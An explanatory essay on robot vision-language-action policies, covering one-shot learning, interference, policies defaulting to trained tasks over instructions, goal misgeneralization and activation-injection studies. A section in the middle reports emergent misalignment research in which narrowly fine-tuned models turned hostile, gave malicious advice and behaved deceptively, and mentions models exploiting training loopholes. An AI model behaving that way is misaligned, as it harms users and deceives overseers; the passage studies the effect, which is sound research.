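Gato's context was too short for it to learn a new task from a demonstration, so Reed and colleagues had to fine-tune it. By August 2026, a robot model could do some of this learning without fine-tuning. Generalist AI's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* (2026) describes a model that takes the last 30 seconds of video, sensor readings and movements as input. An operator puts one demonstration, 3 to 12 seconds long, into that window, and the model then attempts the task with its weights unchanged.

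When prompted with a demonstration, the model succeeded 59% of the time on average across ten short tasks, such as unzipping a pouch and taking money out of a wallet. The developers had not designed the training to produce this ability. They trained the model on continuous stretches of activity, so a prompt that jumped from a finished demonstration to a new scene was unlike anything in its training. Demonstrations recorded in a simulator also worked as prompts, although the training data contained no simulations.

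When the developers put two demonstrations into the context window, one of unzipping a pouch and one of taking money out of it, the robot did both in sequence. Between the two tasks, it repositioned its hands and changed its grip in ways that neither demonstration showed. The apparent two-step plan came from the person who chose the demonstrations, but the network had to produce the transition itself.

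Fine-tuning on five minutes of data for each task, or about 50 demonstrations, produced better results. Ten updates raised average success to 83% while changing the weights by less than 0.15%. Generalist AI takes this to mean that fine-tuning slightly rearranges knowledge the model already has. That is plausible, but a small change in weights does not guarantee a small change in behaviour, since one number was enough to reverse every move in the row of five cells.

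As with Gato, the model loses what it learned from a demonstration once the demonstration leaves the context window. The effects of fine-tuning last into later episodes, but only because the developers ran the training and kept the new version.

### When one task harms another

The clearest interference in robot policies appeared in the same experiments that demonstrated transfer between robots. *Open X-Embodiment* compared RT-1, a 35-million-parameter network trained on one robot's data, with RT-1-X, an identical network trained on data pooled across robots. Pooling mostly helped on five small datasets, where RT-1-X succeeded about 50% more often on average than RT-1, but RT-1-X did worse than RT-1 on large datasets.

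| Robot and test site | RT-1, one robot's data | RT-1-X, pooled data | RT-2-X, pooled data, 55 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| WidowX, Stanford | 40% | 27% | 50% |
| WidowX, Berkeley | 30% | 27% | 30% |
| Google robot | 92% | 73% | 91% |

The researchers concluded that RT-1-X was too small to absorb so much varied data. RT-2-X, with over a thousand times as many parameters, showed almost no drop in performance, although it also had the advantage of training on web data. Interference of this kind shows that tasks compete for the same weights, but not that they use the same skills.

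Interference still occurs with closely related tasks. *ClothDojo* (2026) trained one policy to flatten garments and then fold them, using equal amounts of data for each task. The policy had to decide from the camera image which task to do. It sometimes completed the whole job, but it was worse at folding than a policy trained only to fold.

Interference sometimes comes from an ambiguous prompt. Ai and colleagues sorted their laundry demonstrations by quality and speed, and trained versions of π0.7 on the best 30%, the best 50%, the best 80% and all of them. Adding the weaker demonstrations could make the policy worse when the prompts had no labels for speed and quality, but with the labels the policy kept improving, so interference became transfer. In terms of π(a | o, g), the unlabelled prompt g stood for both good and clumsy folding, so the network learned a mixture of the two.

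Forgetting is interference over time, in which fine-tuning on one task worsens performance on tasks the network learned earlier. Measuring it requires fine-tuning on task i and then testing every other task j. The Toyota and GEN-1.5 results mostly concern task i. If a robot learns to open jars in ten updates, that doesn't show whether it can still unzip a pouch.

There are some indirect signs of forgetting. Generalist AI noticed that GEN-1.5 improvised more after fewer fine-tuning updates, and suggests that a lightly adapted model can draw on more of what it learned before. Developers also try to prevent forgetting. In π0.7, the training signal from the action expert does not pass back into the vision-language backbone. Ai and colleagues mixed ordinary image-editing and video data into the image generator's training to preserve its general knowledge. *Benchmarking the Generality of Vision-Language-Action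 Models* (2025) uses π0, a predecessor of π0.7, to examine whether robot training damages wider vision and language abilities.

A network can perform worse on a task after fine-tuning and still have the skill. One of the Toyota team's fine-tuned policies turned a cup upside down in only 33.5% of simulated trials, far below both the broad policy it came from and the policy trained from scratch. In 89 of the 200 trials, the arm stayed where it was until time ran out. When the team changed the conditions, the arm no longer got stuck. The policy had probably kept the skill but learned a bad response to one kind of starting scene.

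### Narrow training and general conduct

Fine-tuning a chatbot on a narrow task can also change how it behaves in unrelated contexts. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models only to write insecure computer code. The models then expressed hostility to humans, gave malicious advice and behaved deceptively in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Later work found related effects in models trained to forget a narrow concept and in models that learned during training to exploit loopholes in apparently harmless tasks.

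Such results come closer than ordinary transfer does to being evidence for a unitary agent, because what spreads between tasks looks like an attitude. If a translator trained on bad French also began giving dangerous medical advice, it would be harder to regard translation and medical advice as independent services.

In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, Gulati and Raval (2026) looked for the effect in a model that handles images. They used the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, the model from which Physical Intelligence built π0.7's backbone. They fine-tuned it on 1,500 examples that paired photographs of faces with racist answers, then asked it 250 questions about unrelated everyday images and 150 without images. Another AI model scored each answer from 0 for harmless to 100 for severely misaligned, and they kept the worst of three answers to each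 question.

The average score on the everyday images rose from 1.4 before fine-tuning to 70.7 after, and the score on questions without images reached 41.2. A lighter version of the training, which adjusted far fewer parameters, produced scores of 39.1 with images and only 1.2 without. Gulati and Raval report the first of these scores, 39.12 ± 1.51, again for a model whose training data was only 10% harmful, so one of the two figures may be a copying error. Further training on harmless examples reduced the effect but did not remove it.

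The lightly trained model makes it harder to describe the effect as a change in one underlying character. It gave harmful answers about unrelated pictures but behaved almost normally when there was no picture. A person who had become cruel would probably be cruel in both situations. The training may instead have made the model more likely to play a hostile role, which images resembling the training data brought out even when they showed other subjects. The heavier training made that role much more common in plain text too.

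Nobody appears to have shown emergent misalignment in a VLA's actions. Gulati and Raval discuss robots, but they tested written answers and did not train a robot policy. A comparable experiment would fine-tune a VLA to handle glasses roughly, then test whether it became careless with knives or around people. The result is hard to predict. π0.7 learned to associate the same quality scores with good and bad performance on many tasks, so it may have a general representation of clumsy work that narrow training could strengthen. If carelessness did spread this way, it would be a shared manner of working and need not involve any intent to cause damage. Hostile intentions are a more serious concern where the backbone also plans the robot's jobs.

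### Shared skills without a shared goal

Transfer shows that tasks share something inside the network. In the better-controlled experiments, this includes skill at handling objects, knowledge of the names of things, and an ability to cope with changed conditions. A policy can have all of these without a goal that spans its tasks. For example, Gato's experience of putting a red block on a blue one helped it put a blue block on a green one, even though the new task required it to leave the red block alone.

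Some experiments suggest that policies pursue goals within an episode. After GEN-1.5 learned to sweep a block into a bowl with a brush, the developers gave the robot a dustpan. It lifted the block with the dustpan and tipped it into the bowl, a movement absent from its fine-tuning data and, as far as the developers know, from its earlier training. When a sheet of paper covered the bowl, another version sometimes removed the paper first. Like π0.7's new grip on the shirt, these behaviors are easier to explain if the network represents the result it is meant to produce as well as the movements that usually lead to it. But in each case a person had specified that result through a prompt or fine-tuning.

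Generalist AI fine-tuned models only to place a single block in a single bowl, but found that they sometimes sorted blocks by colour or category, although nobody had asked for sorting and the fine-tuning data did not show it. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to showing a policy with a goal of its own. A simpler explanation is that the earlier training data came from homes, warehouses and factories, where people often sort things, and a table with several blocks and bowls may resemble scenes in which sorting came next.

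Instructions that conflict with sorting would help distinguish these explanations. An experimenter could ask the robot to mix the colours, to put every block in the same bowl, or to leave the blocks alone and wipe the table. If it obeyed, this would suggest that it sorts when the task allows it. If it kept returning to the blocks under all these instructions, and also when the bowls were far away and the scene no longer looked like a sorting job, it would resemble the robot that heads for its charger whatever the prompt.

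## Experiments that remove or change the instruction

Several teams have run tests like this on simpler behaviour than sorting, either leaving the instruction blank or asking for something other than the task the policy had learned in that scene. Many VLAs still carried out a familiar task. If they acted only as prompted, a blank instruction would have left them with nothing to do, as it does for both programs in the row of five cells.

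### Leaving the instruction out

In *LangForce*, Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a VLA without instructions, using only camera images and movements. It succeeded 44.6% of the time on 24 tasks from RoboCasa, a simulated household benchmark, compared with 47.8% for the same kind of model trained with instructions. With 50 attempts per task, chance alone could produce a gap that small. The scenes showed which task to do. For example, a can near an open drawer meant that the task was to put the can in the drawer and close it.

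Lian and colleagues repeated the experiment on LIBERO, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks that most of the later studies also use.

| LIBERO tasks | Success when trained with instructions | Success when trained without |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 97.8% | 90.2% |
| Object | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| Long | 92.0% | 86.0% |
| Goal | 97.4% | 9.8% |

In the Spatial, Object and Long groups, each scene has a single task. All ten Goal tasks share one scene, so a policy without instructions has to guess among them, and 9.8% is about what guessing would give.

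Instructions seem to matter more when the data is varied. On two large collections of real robot recordings, leaving out the instructions raised the model's error in predicting movements by about 60%, from 0.08 to 0.13, though Lian and colleagues call these figures comparable. The model trained without instructions also failed almost every time in a simulator that looked different from the recordings.

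These models were never trained with instructions, so their success doesn't show that an ordinary VLA would ignore one. In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing that by deleting the instruction from three VLAs that had been trained with instructions. OpenVLA-OFT's success rate on LIBERO fell from 97.1% to 69.1%, π0.5's from 96.9% to 51.7%, and that of its predecessor, π0, from 94.2% to 18.5%. On LIBERO's Goal tasks, none of the three succeeded more than 10.2% of the time without the instruction. The fine-tuning data probably contained nothing like a blank instruction, so part of π0's drop may have come from the unfamiliar input rather than the missing information.

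### Asking for a different task

Fang and colleagues then gave the same policies instructions that conflicted with their training. They wrote 50 new tasks for LIBERO scenes, such as picking up an object that had only been in the background. The robot could in principle do each task, but fine-tuning had taught it to do something else in that scene.

| Policy | Completed the requested task | Completed the scene's trained task instead |
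|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 13.2% | 60.9% |

Instead of the requested task, the policies usually completed one that nobody had asked for. Policies that lacked the skill would have fumbled, so the low scores don't simply mean that the requested tasks were too hard. Fang and colleagues also removed the object that belonged to the trained task from 15 of the scenes. Average success on the requested tasks then doubled, from 20% to 40%, so the policies had been able to do some of the tasks they failed.

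The instruction still had some influence. Fang and colleagues plotted where π0.5 closed its gripper over 50 attempts. With the trained instruction, the points clustered tightly around the trained object, and with a blank instruction most were still there. With a conflicting instruction, some were at the requested object and others were near the trained one.

The same bias appeared on a real arm. Fang and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 on 20 demonstrations of one task in each scene and only one demonstration of each alternative. In a scene with three identical white cups, the robot mostly practised on the middle one. When asked for the left or right cup, ten times each, it went for the correct one in only 20% to 30% of attempts. It did much better with some objects that were not in the fine-tuning data, picking up a cube in 50% of attempts and a small basketball in 60%, so a learned default can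 hide abilities that the policy has.

An image can override even simple directional instructions. In a test of 100 cases in *LA4VLA* (2026), a policy moved in the instructed direction 98% of the time when the image matched the instruction. When a conflicting image was substituted, opposite instructions no longer led to clearly different movements.

### Why the scene can replace the instruction

Reading the instruction helps a policy only if the instruction adds something that the image doesn't already show. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify*, and Lian and colleagues both use information theory to work out how much it can add. They start from entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. H(g | o) is the uncertainty about the instruction g that remains for someone who has seen the image o:

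H(g | o) = −Σ p(g | o) log₂ p(g | o)

The sum covers all the instructions that might come with the image, and for a whole dataset one takes the average over images. Mutual information, I(a; g | o), is the amount by which the instruction reduces uncertainty about the correct action a, once the policy has the image:

I(a; g | o) = H(a | o) − H(a | o, g)

Mutual information is symmetric, so it is also the amount by which the action reduces uncertainty about the instruction:

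I(a; g | o) = H(g | o) − H(g | o, a)

The last term can't be negative, and therefore

I(a; g | o) ≤ H(g | o)

An observer who has seen the scene can learn from the robot's movements at most what the scene left uncertain about the instruction.

Suppose a kitchen scene comes with "put the mug in the sink" 95% of the time and "wipe the counter" 5% of the time. The entropy of the instruction given the scene is 0.95 × log₂(1/0.95) + 0.05 × log₂(1/0.05), or about 0.29 bits, so the instruction can add at most that much information beyond what the scene provides. If the scene comes with ten equally likely instructions, the limit is log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits.

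The limit matters because behaviour cloning minimises this kind of uncertainty. The lowest loss a policy can reach is H(a | o, g) if it uses the instruction and H(a | o) if it doesn't. In the kitchen with the mug, the difference is at most 0.29 bits. A policy that always reached for the mug would succeed 95% of the time, and an ordinary test on the same mix of instructions would make it look as if it followed them.

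Xu and colleagues add that a policy that uses only the image is simpler, so training tends to produce one. This is a claim about neural networks and doesn't follow from the inequality. Fang and colleagues' results suggest that other factors matter too, since π0 and OpenVLA-OFT had both been fine-tuned on LIBERO but relied on the scene to very different degrees. Lian and colleagues go further and say the limit prevents a model from learning to use the instruction. That would follow only if the entropy were zero, but it is 0.29 bits, so a model can still gain something by using the instruction.

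Xu and colleagues also point out that a recording contains many images but only one instruction. Once the arm is above the mug, the image alone is enough to identify the task. Suppose there are ten equally likely tasks, and a recording has 100 frames, with the image revealing the task after the first 10. The instruction can add 3.32 bits in each of those 10 frames but almost nothing in the other 90, for an average of 0.33 bits. The moment when the arm chooses a target matters most to the client but makes up only a small part of the training.

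In *RoboFollow*, Guo, Xie and colleagues (2026) measured this entropy from each task's starting scene. LIBERO averages 0.88 bits, of which the ten Goal tasks contribute about 0.83. The team built a benchmark with 3.78 bits by fitting 75 tasks into six starting scenes, four of which have 16 tasks each. On this benchmark, π0.5 made the selection specified by the task's instruction 55.7% of the time on average, but only 12.3% when given an empty instruction instead. As expected from the derivation, a vision shortcut was of little use on data with many tasks per scene.

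### Instructions that override the scene

However, high scene entropy didn't make the policies reliable. In RoboFollow's tests of spatial relations, π0.5 scored 99.1% with the objects in their usual arrangement and 45.5% after Guo and colleagues swapped their positions. In the tests of colours, sizes and shapes, it scored 100% on trained instructions and 32.4% on new combinations of familiar words. π0.5 was using the instruction largely as a label for a task it had memorised.

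Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, designed an experiment to separate this failure from the vision shortcut. They tested six VLAs on LIBERO tasks and recorded where the gripper first closed. When they swapped the positions of the requested object and another object, five of the policies almost always closed the gripper at the requested object's old position. The sixth, π0.5, usually did the same but reached the correct object in 42 of 200 attempts.

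Either the scene or the instruction could explain this result, because both pointed to the old position. Zhang and colleagues therefore kept the scene the same and asked for a different object in it. OpenVLA-OFT and two other policies went to the same place as before, so they were using the vision shortcut. But π0, its variant π0-FAST, and usually π0.5 went to where the requested object had stood in its own training scene. When asked for soup, for example, the arm might go to where the soup used to be and pick up the butter.

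Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, found the same pattern when they changed either the instruction or the scene in 381 attempts by π0.5. In 69% of attempts, the policy carried out a task from its training or a mixture of such tasks. It followed the new requirement at least approximately in 27%, and its movement was incoherent in only 4%. For example, when asked to put a plate on a cabinet, it could put a bowl there instead, as it had learned to do.

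The inequality explains these failures too, with the roles reversed. If s is the arrangement of the objects, then

I(a; s | g) ≤ H(s | g)

If the soup always stood in the same place during training, H(s | g) is close to zero for the instruction "pick up the soup", and the policy can learn to reach for that place without ever finding the soup in the image. It still needs the camera for small corrections. Chen and colleagues observed such a correction when they moved a target by 10 cm and the arm followed it. When they swapped two objects and also shifted them, the arm tracked the wrong object, the one now near the target's old position, in all nine attempts.

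Other tests show which parts of an instruction have an effect. Wulff (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, found that π0.5 and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7 reacted strongly to blank instructions and to changes in directional words, but much less to rephrasing or to the name of an object that wasn't there. Treating paraphrases alike is useful, but a robot asked for a mug that isn't there should not pick up something else. *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (2026) found that corrections to a movement already under way had little effect on the publicly available models it tested. In an analysis of failed episodes, the arm moved in the correct direction 60.6% of the time for left and right and 52.6% for up and down, compared with about 50% by chance.

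### Remedies

Researchers have tried to fix these failures by changing the training data, the way the policy learns from it, or how the finished policy computes its actions.

Chen and colleagues added demonstrations in which the same instruction required different movements because the objects stood elsewhere, which raises H(s | g). They made many of these by mirroring simulated scenes and replaying the mirrored movements. For one group of tasks, they first mirrored the scenes from front to back, and success on the original tasks fell from 94% to 24% because the mirrored scenes looked too much like the originals for the policy to tell which movement to make. Mirroring from left to right, or shifting the objects as well, solved this problem. The demonstrations therefore have to vary in ways the camera can detect.

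Lian and colleagues changed what training rewards. Their method, LangForce, trains one branch of the network with the instruction and another without it, and uses the ratio between their predictions:

log π(a | o, g) − log p(a | o)

This quantity is large only when the instruction makes the action more likely than the image alone would. In *APT*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) instead changed the order of training, first teaching the action expert to produce movements from images and adding language only afterwards. They argue that an untrained action expert learns the vision shortcut and damages the backbone's understanding of language.

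Fang and colleagues' remedy, Counterfactual Action Guidance (CAG), leaves the policy's weights unchanged. It computes one action with the instruction, a_g, and another without it, a₀, then combines them:

a = a₀ + ω(a_g − a₀)

With ω = 1, this is the policy's normal action. Fang and colleagues set ω to 1.5 for π0.5, which makes the instruction's effect on the action 50% larger.

Zhang and colleagues found a problem with strengthening the whole instruction. In π0.5, the words affect the action directly and also through the image, where they help locate the object. By a stricter count than before, the unmodified policy reached moved objects in 29 of 200 attempts. Blocking the route through the image reduced this to zero, while blocking the direct route raised it to 64. Their remedy, Pathway-Separated Guidance (PSG), therefore strengthens the words' effect through the image and subtracts their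 direct effect.

| Remedy | Test | Success without it | Success with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added demonstrations (Chen and colleagues) | Swapped objects in simulation | 36% | 59% |
| Added demonstrations (Chen and colleagues) | Unfamiliar positions on a real arm | 8% | 88% |
| LangForce | Four tasks in an unfamiliar simulator | 55.2% | 66.5% |
| APT | Moved or newly requested objects | 11% (π0.5) | 27% |
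| CAG | Conflicting instructions | 13.2% | 21.7% |
| PSG | Moved objects | 16.6% | 40.8% |

The tests differ too much to rank the remedies by these figures, and some remedies fix one failure but worsen another. With CAG, π0.5 reached a moved can of soup in 5 of 50 attempts, down from 21 without it. In most attempts the gripper closed on the butter in the soup's old place, so CAG had also strengthened the memorised response. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, CAG lowered success on the original LIBERO tasks from 96.7% to 87.7%, compared with 95.2% for PSG.

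LangForce has a similar weakness. On the Goal tasks in *APT*'s comparison, it handled new requests better than π0.5 (11% against 0%) but did much worse when objects had been moved (4% against 38%). The two models have different backbones, so the method may not account for the whole difference. APT itself did less well when Zhang and colleagues tested it, succeeding 18.8% of the time when objects had been moved, compared with 31.7% for π0.5.

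A better backbone isn't enough to make a policy follow instructions either. Guo and colleagues asked 20 questions about the objects in one of their scenes. π0.5's fine-tuned backbone answered 3 correctly, and the newer Qwen3-VL answered 19. But when they built a policy on Qwen3-VL and swapped the objects, it selected the instructed target only 6.3% of the time. A backbone's ability to locate an object doesn't help if nothing in training made the arm's movements depend on that ability.

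Varied demonstrations produced the largest improvement, from 3 successes in 40 to 35 in 40 on the real arm, with the same number of demonstrations for both policies. But this test covered only new positions, and new wording may require a different kind of variety.

### Goals left over from training

AI safety researchers had already studied a similar failure in video games. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained a program by trial and error to play CoinRun, in which a character runs past enemies and obstacles to collect a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the character still avoided the dangers skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

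Langosco and colleagues called this goal misgeneralization, meaning that the program kept its skills in the new situation but used them to pursue a goal its developers had not intended. "Get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward in every training level, so nothing in training had favoured the intended goal. To identify more exactly what the program had learned, they made the wall at the end of the level passable. The character ran through the wall all 114 times it reached it, so its goal was better described as going right than as reaching the wall.

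In another game, the program earned rewards for opening chests, each of which needed a key. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, where collecting every key was a good strategy. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest.

Placing the coin at random in 2% of CoinRun's training levels greatly reduced the failure. This variation carries very little information by the measure used for instructions, so the result is another reason not to treat a low limit as proof that a network can't learn the distinction. However, CoinRun's program learned from rewards rather than demonstrations.

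More variation doesn't always solve the problem. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reports that agents trained for the best average result in randomly varied grid worlds still learned the wrong goals. Agents did better when training focused on the environments with the highest regret, which is the gap between an agent's score and the best possible score. This might help in the kitchen example because a policy that always goes for the mug loses little on average but has the largest possible regret when someone asks it to wipe the counter.

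### Whether a default is a habit or a goal

The policies in these experiments often fall back on a default when the instruction is missing or conflicts with their training, so they do not act only as prompted. In the row of five cells, an engineer had to add the line "if g is blank, go to cell 3". Imitation learning seems to have given these VLAs a similar default without anyone intending it.

Calling such a policy a service that ignores its client is a fair description of what the client sees, particularly with OpenVLA-OFT, but "ignores" is too strong for some of the others. A changed instruction still affects the computation inside the policy, as *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) found, and often the only thing it fails to change is which object the arm picks. The description also doesn't explain why the robot puts away a bowl that nobody mentioned. Drexler found it more natural to describe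 actions that serve no client in terms of goals, but something without a goal can also act without serving a client, as an alarm clock does when it rings on a holiday.

The default could be a habit, in which a familiar scene or phrase triggers a familiar movement. It could also be a goal held in the weights, in which case the policy would find another way to reach the outcome when the usual one was blocked. To tell these apart, an experimenter could, for example, give π0.5 a blank instruction in the scene where it learned to put a bowl on a cabinet, with a tall box between the arm and the bowl. If the arm repeatedly went round the box or moved it aside to get the bowl, that would be evidence of a goal. If it ran into the box or stopped, the default would look more like a habit.

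Langosco and colleagues drew the same distinction in a small grid world, using Orseau and colleagues' calculation for comparing agent and device descriptions. One policy had memorised a path and behaved at random when it started elsewhere. The calculation gave it a 7% probability of being an agent. Another policy went to the goal's old location from any starting point. Although this was the wrong place, its probability of being an agent was over 99.9%.

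The closest experiments on VLAs did not test defaults. *VLSA* (2025) added obstacles to LIBERO scenes and gave the policies their usual instructions. π0.5 avoided a collision in at most 18.7% of episodes and OpenVLA-OFT in at most 15.1%. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (2026), which uses the same benchmark, reports that the obstacles stood near the target or on the arm's path. But *Zero-Shot Reactive Obstacle Avoidance for Generative Robot Policies* (2026) notes that at least one group of LIBERO's demonstrations contains no obstacles. The policies may therefore never have learned to avoid them, and a policy can fail such a test because it lacks the skill, whatever it was steering towards.

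The test therefore needs a comparison in which the experimenter asks for the same task with the same obstacle in place.

| Works around the obstacle when asked to do the task | Works around it by default | What this suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | A goal held in the weights |
| Yes | No | A habit |
| No | No | Nothing, because the policy may lack the skill |

Some current models might pass the part of the test that includes an instruction. GEN-1.5, for instance, sometimes removed a sheet of paper covering the bowl it was supposed to fill. The obstacle should also be of a kind that the demonstrations of the default task didn't include, because otherwise the detour could be part of the habit.

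Until someone runs this test, "habit" fits the evidence better. The arm's 10 cm corrections show that the policies don't replay a fixed movement, but adjusting a reach is much easier than finding another route. When Chen and colleagues swapped the objects, the arm reached for the familiar place and picked the wrong object. A policy trying to bring about the trained outcome would have reason to avoid this. When Fang and colleagues removed the trained object, the policies followed the instruction more often. This result is weaker evidence, since a policy might also drop a goal it could no longer achieve.

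Passing the test would not make a policy a unitary agent. The defaults differ from scene to scene, so a policy that worked around obstacles to reach them would have many small goals, each tied to a particular phrase or arrangement of objects. The goal of going right in CoinRun was broader, because the character kept going right in levels it had never seen. To be a unitary agent, a VLA would need the same default across unfamiliar rooms and unrelated instructions, like the robot that heads for its charger whatever the prompt. None of these experiments found such a default.

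## What studies of the network's internals show

Two policies can behave identically and still work differently inside, as the programs for the row of five cells did. Anyone who has a neural network's weights can record its internal values while the policy runs, change them and see what the robot does. Several teams have done this with VLAs and found many stored routines tied to particular scenes and a smaller number of parts that many tasks share. They found no goal common to all tasks, but nobody seems to have looked for one.

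### Probes, features and injection

Each layer of a transformer turns every token into a list of numbers, often a thousand or more, called activations. Researchers use several tools to work out what these numbers represent.

A linear probe is a weighted sum of the network's activations, fitted to predict some fact, such as which task the policy is doing. If it also predicts that fact on new recordings, the activations contain the information, though the policy may not use it.

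A sparse autoencoder breaks the activations down into simpler patterns called features. It learns a dictionary of perhaps two thousand features and writes each list of activations x as a sum of a few of them:

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₙdₙ

Each dᵢ is a feature and zᵢ is its strength. At any moment, nearly all the strengths are zero. If a feature becomes active whenever the gripper closes on something, a researcher might guess that it represents grasping. The researcher can test this by steering, which means adding more of dᵢ to the activations while the robot is working.

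Activation injection replaces the activations in one episode with values recorded in another. What we learn from it depends on where in the network the values are injected. Suppose a robot follows the shared rule from the row of five cells, direction = c × sign(g − o). In one run it starts in cell 2 and its goal is cell 3, so the rule gives "right". In another run it starts in cell 5 and its goal is cell 1. If an engineer injects the recorded "right" into the second run, only the movement transfers, and the robot drives into the end of the row. If the engineer instead injects the recorded goal, g = 3, the task transfers, and the robot goes left and stops at cell 3.

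### Replaying one task in the scene of another

Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, used all these tools on five VLAs in more than 420,000 episodes, nearly all simulated. In their main experiment, they recorded π0.5's activations as it completed one task, A. They then put the policy in the scene for another task, B, gave it B's instruction, and at every step replaced the activations in the last two of the action expert's 18 layers with those recorded at the same step of task A.

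To see which task the robot followed, they compared its movement aₜ at each step with the movements in ordinary runs of the two tasks:

Δₜ = cos(aₜ, aₜᴬ) − cos(aₜ, aₜᴮ)

The cosine is 1 when two movements have the same direction and −1 when they are opposite, so a positive Δₜ means the robot was moving more like it did in task A. The main count leaves out steps where the two cosines were nearly equal. A second count includes them, and for X-VLA and GR00T it uses the velocity of the robot's hand instead of the commands.

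| Policy | Episodes in main count | Followed task A, main count | Followed task A, second count | Completed task B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 1,968 | 99.6% | 99.6% | 2.6% |
| X-VLA | 3,150 | 99.8% | 52.8% | 0.0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 1,079 | 96.4% | 77.9% | 5.0% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 270 | 57.0% | 6.7% | 0.0% |
| SmolVLA | 720 | 52.1% | 52.1% | 0.0% |

Grant and colleagues conclude that these policies contain stored routines that move the arm to fixed positions regardless of what is there. Injecting random values of the same size into π0.5 gave a rate of 45.5%, about chance level, so the effect depends on the content of the recording.

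However, the 99.6% result for π0.5 is weaker evidence for this conclusion than it appears. After the expert's last layer, only a short calculation remains before the movement, and it doesn't use the camera image. Overwriting that layer therefore comes close to replaying the recorded movements, like injecting "right" in the row of cells. Consistent with this, when Grant and colleagues reused both the activations and the starting random noise from task A, π0.5 produced exactly the same action as in task A. The scoring is also lenient. In a smaller test of 54 episodes, 87% still counted as following task A after the researchers shuffled the recorded steps.

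The differences between policies are also hard to interpret. Grant and colleagues attribute SmolVLA's low rate to the way its action layers alternate between attending to the language-vision part and to one another. But they could replace only part of what each SmolVLA layer passes on, so the rate may be low partly because SmolVLA received less of the injected signal.

They repeated the experiment on a real arm, after fine-tuning π0.5 on 335 demonstrations of seven tabletop tasks. When the instruction was to put a plush toy in a bowl, injecting the activations for stacking blocks made the arm reach for the blocks in 26 of 26 trials. When the instruction was to stack blocks, injecting the activations for the plush toy task made the arm carry out that task in 18 of 26 trials. In the other eight, it reached for the toy, failed to grasp it, and then did something else. Without injection, the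 arm did not switch tasks in any of 49 trials.

Next they moved the object 10 to 15 cm from its recorded position. In all 50 trials, the injected policy still closed and released the gripper at the recorded position, sometimes on the wrong block and sometimes on nothing. Without injection, π0.5 reached for the object in its new place, so the fixed coordinates came from the recording.

One observation does fit the idea of stored routines. When the recording ended and π0.5 resumed control, it performed fragments of its trained tasks at the positions where it had learned them. This resembles the default behaviors that appeared when experimenters removed or changed the instruction.

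### Where the policy holds its current task

Edits to earlier layers are more informative because the later layers can still respond to the scene. In a scene where several tasks were possible, Grant and colleagues replaced the instruction with meaningless filler of the same length. π0.5 then completed the chosen task in 12 of 150 episodes, compared with 139 when it received the real instruction. The researchers averaged the change that the real instruction made to activations in an early layer of the backbone, and added this single vector at each position where the instruction would have been. With the vector added, π0.5 succeeded in 113 of 150 episodes, compared with 6 for a random vector of the same size and 2 for a vector from a different task.

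Other forms of this edit worked on three more policies. The table gives the best edit for each one.

| Policy | Filler only | Filler with edit | Filler with random edit | Real instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 8% | 91% | 4% | 93% |
| SmolVLA | 0% | 88% | 0% | 92% |
| X-VLA | 2% | 56% | 3% | 96% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 3% | 93% | 10% | 91% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 20% | 27% | 20% | 100% |

OpenVLA-OFT processes images, words and actions in a single stack of layers, but some policies, such as SmolVLA, have a separate action part. Grant and colleagues conclude that in these policies the language-vision part selects the task and the action part executes it. Their experiments on SmolVLA support this. When they injected activations recorded during a task into the action part, the arm followed that task 78.6% of the time and often reached for the wrong place. When they injected activations into the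 language-vision part instead, the arm followed the recorded task only 25.6% of the time and tended to stall until time ran out.

The division is only partial. Probes could identify the task with up to 76.4% accuracy from π0.5's backbone and 66.4% from its action expert. Grant and colleagues then found the 20 values, out of 1,024 in one layer of the expert, that best distinguished four of the tasks, and replaced only those 20 with values from another task. In three of five pairs of tasks, the policy still completed its original task every time, even though a probe could use these values to identify the task.

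The successful edits show that four of the policies have a particular place for the current task, much as the shared rule has a place for g. But each task has its own vector, and the vector for one task did not produce another task. Both an agent that follows orders and a service that handles many kinds of request would need a place for the current task. The edits restored only tasks that the policy could already do in that scene, and Grant and colleagues did not test them against a competing instruction.

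### Success with an empty prompt

Grant and colleagues also gave the policies an empty prompt in LIBERO, the simulated benchmark used in the instruction experiments. Figures in brackets are success rates with the correct instruction, and a dash marks a combination they did not report.

| LIBERO tasks | π0.5 | OpenVLA-OFT | X-VLA | GR00T N1.5 | SmolVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 31.6% (91.0%) | 96.0% (100%) | 60.0% (100%) | 70.0% (93.0%) | 0.0% (89.2%) |
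| Spatial | 55.0% (91.0%) | 58.0% (92.0%) | 48.0% (98.0%) | – | – |
| Long | 56.6% (86.4%) | – | 28.0% (87.6%) | 67.0% (83.0%) | – |
| Goal | 5.8% (92.6%) | 12.0% (98.0%) | 10.0% (94.0%) | 0.0% (97.0%) | – |

The Goal tasks share one scene, so the image again didn't identify which task to do. Lian and colleagues' policy had learned the Object tasks without instructions, which shows that the image is enough to identify those tasks. Yet success on them with an empty prompt ranged from 0% to 96%, so whether a policy acts without an instruction depends on more than whether it could identify the task.

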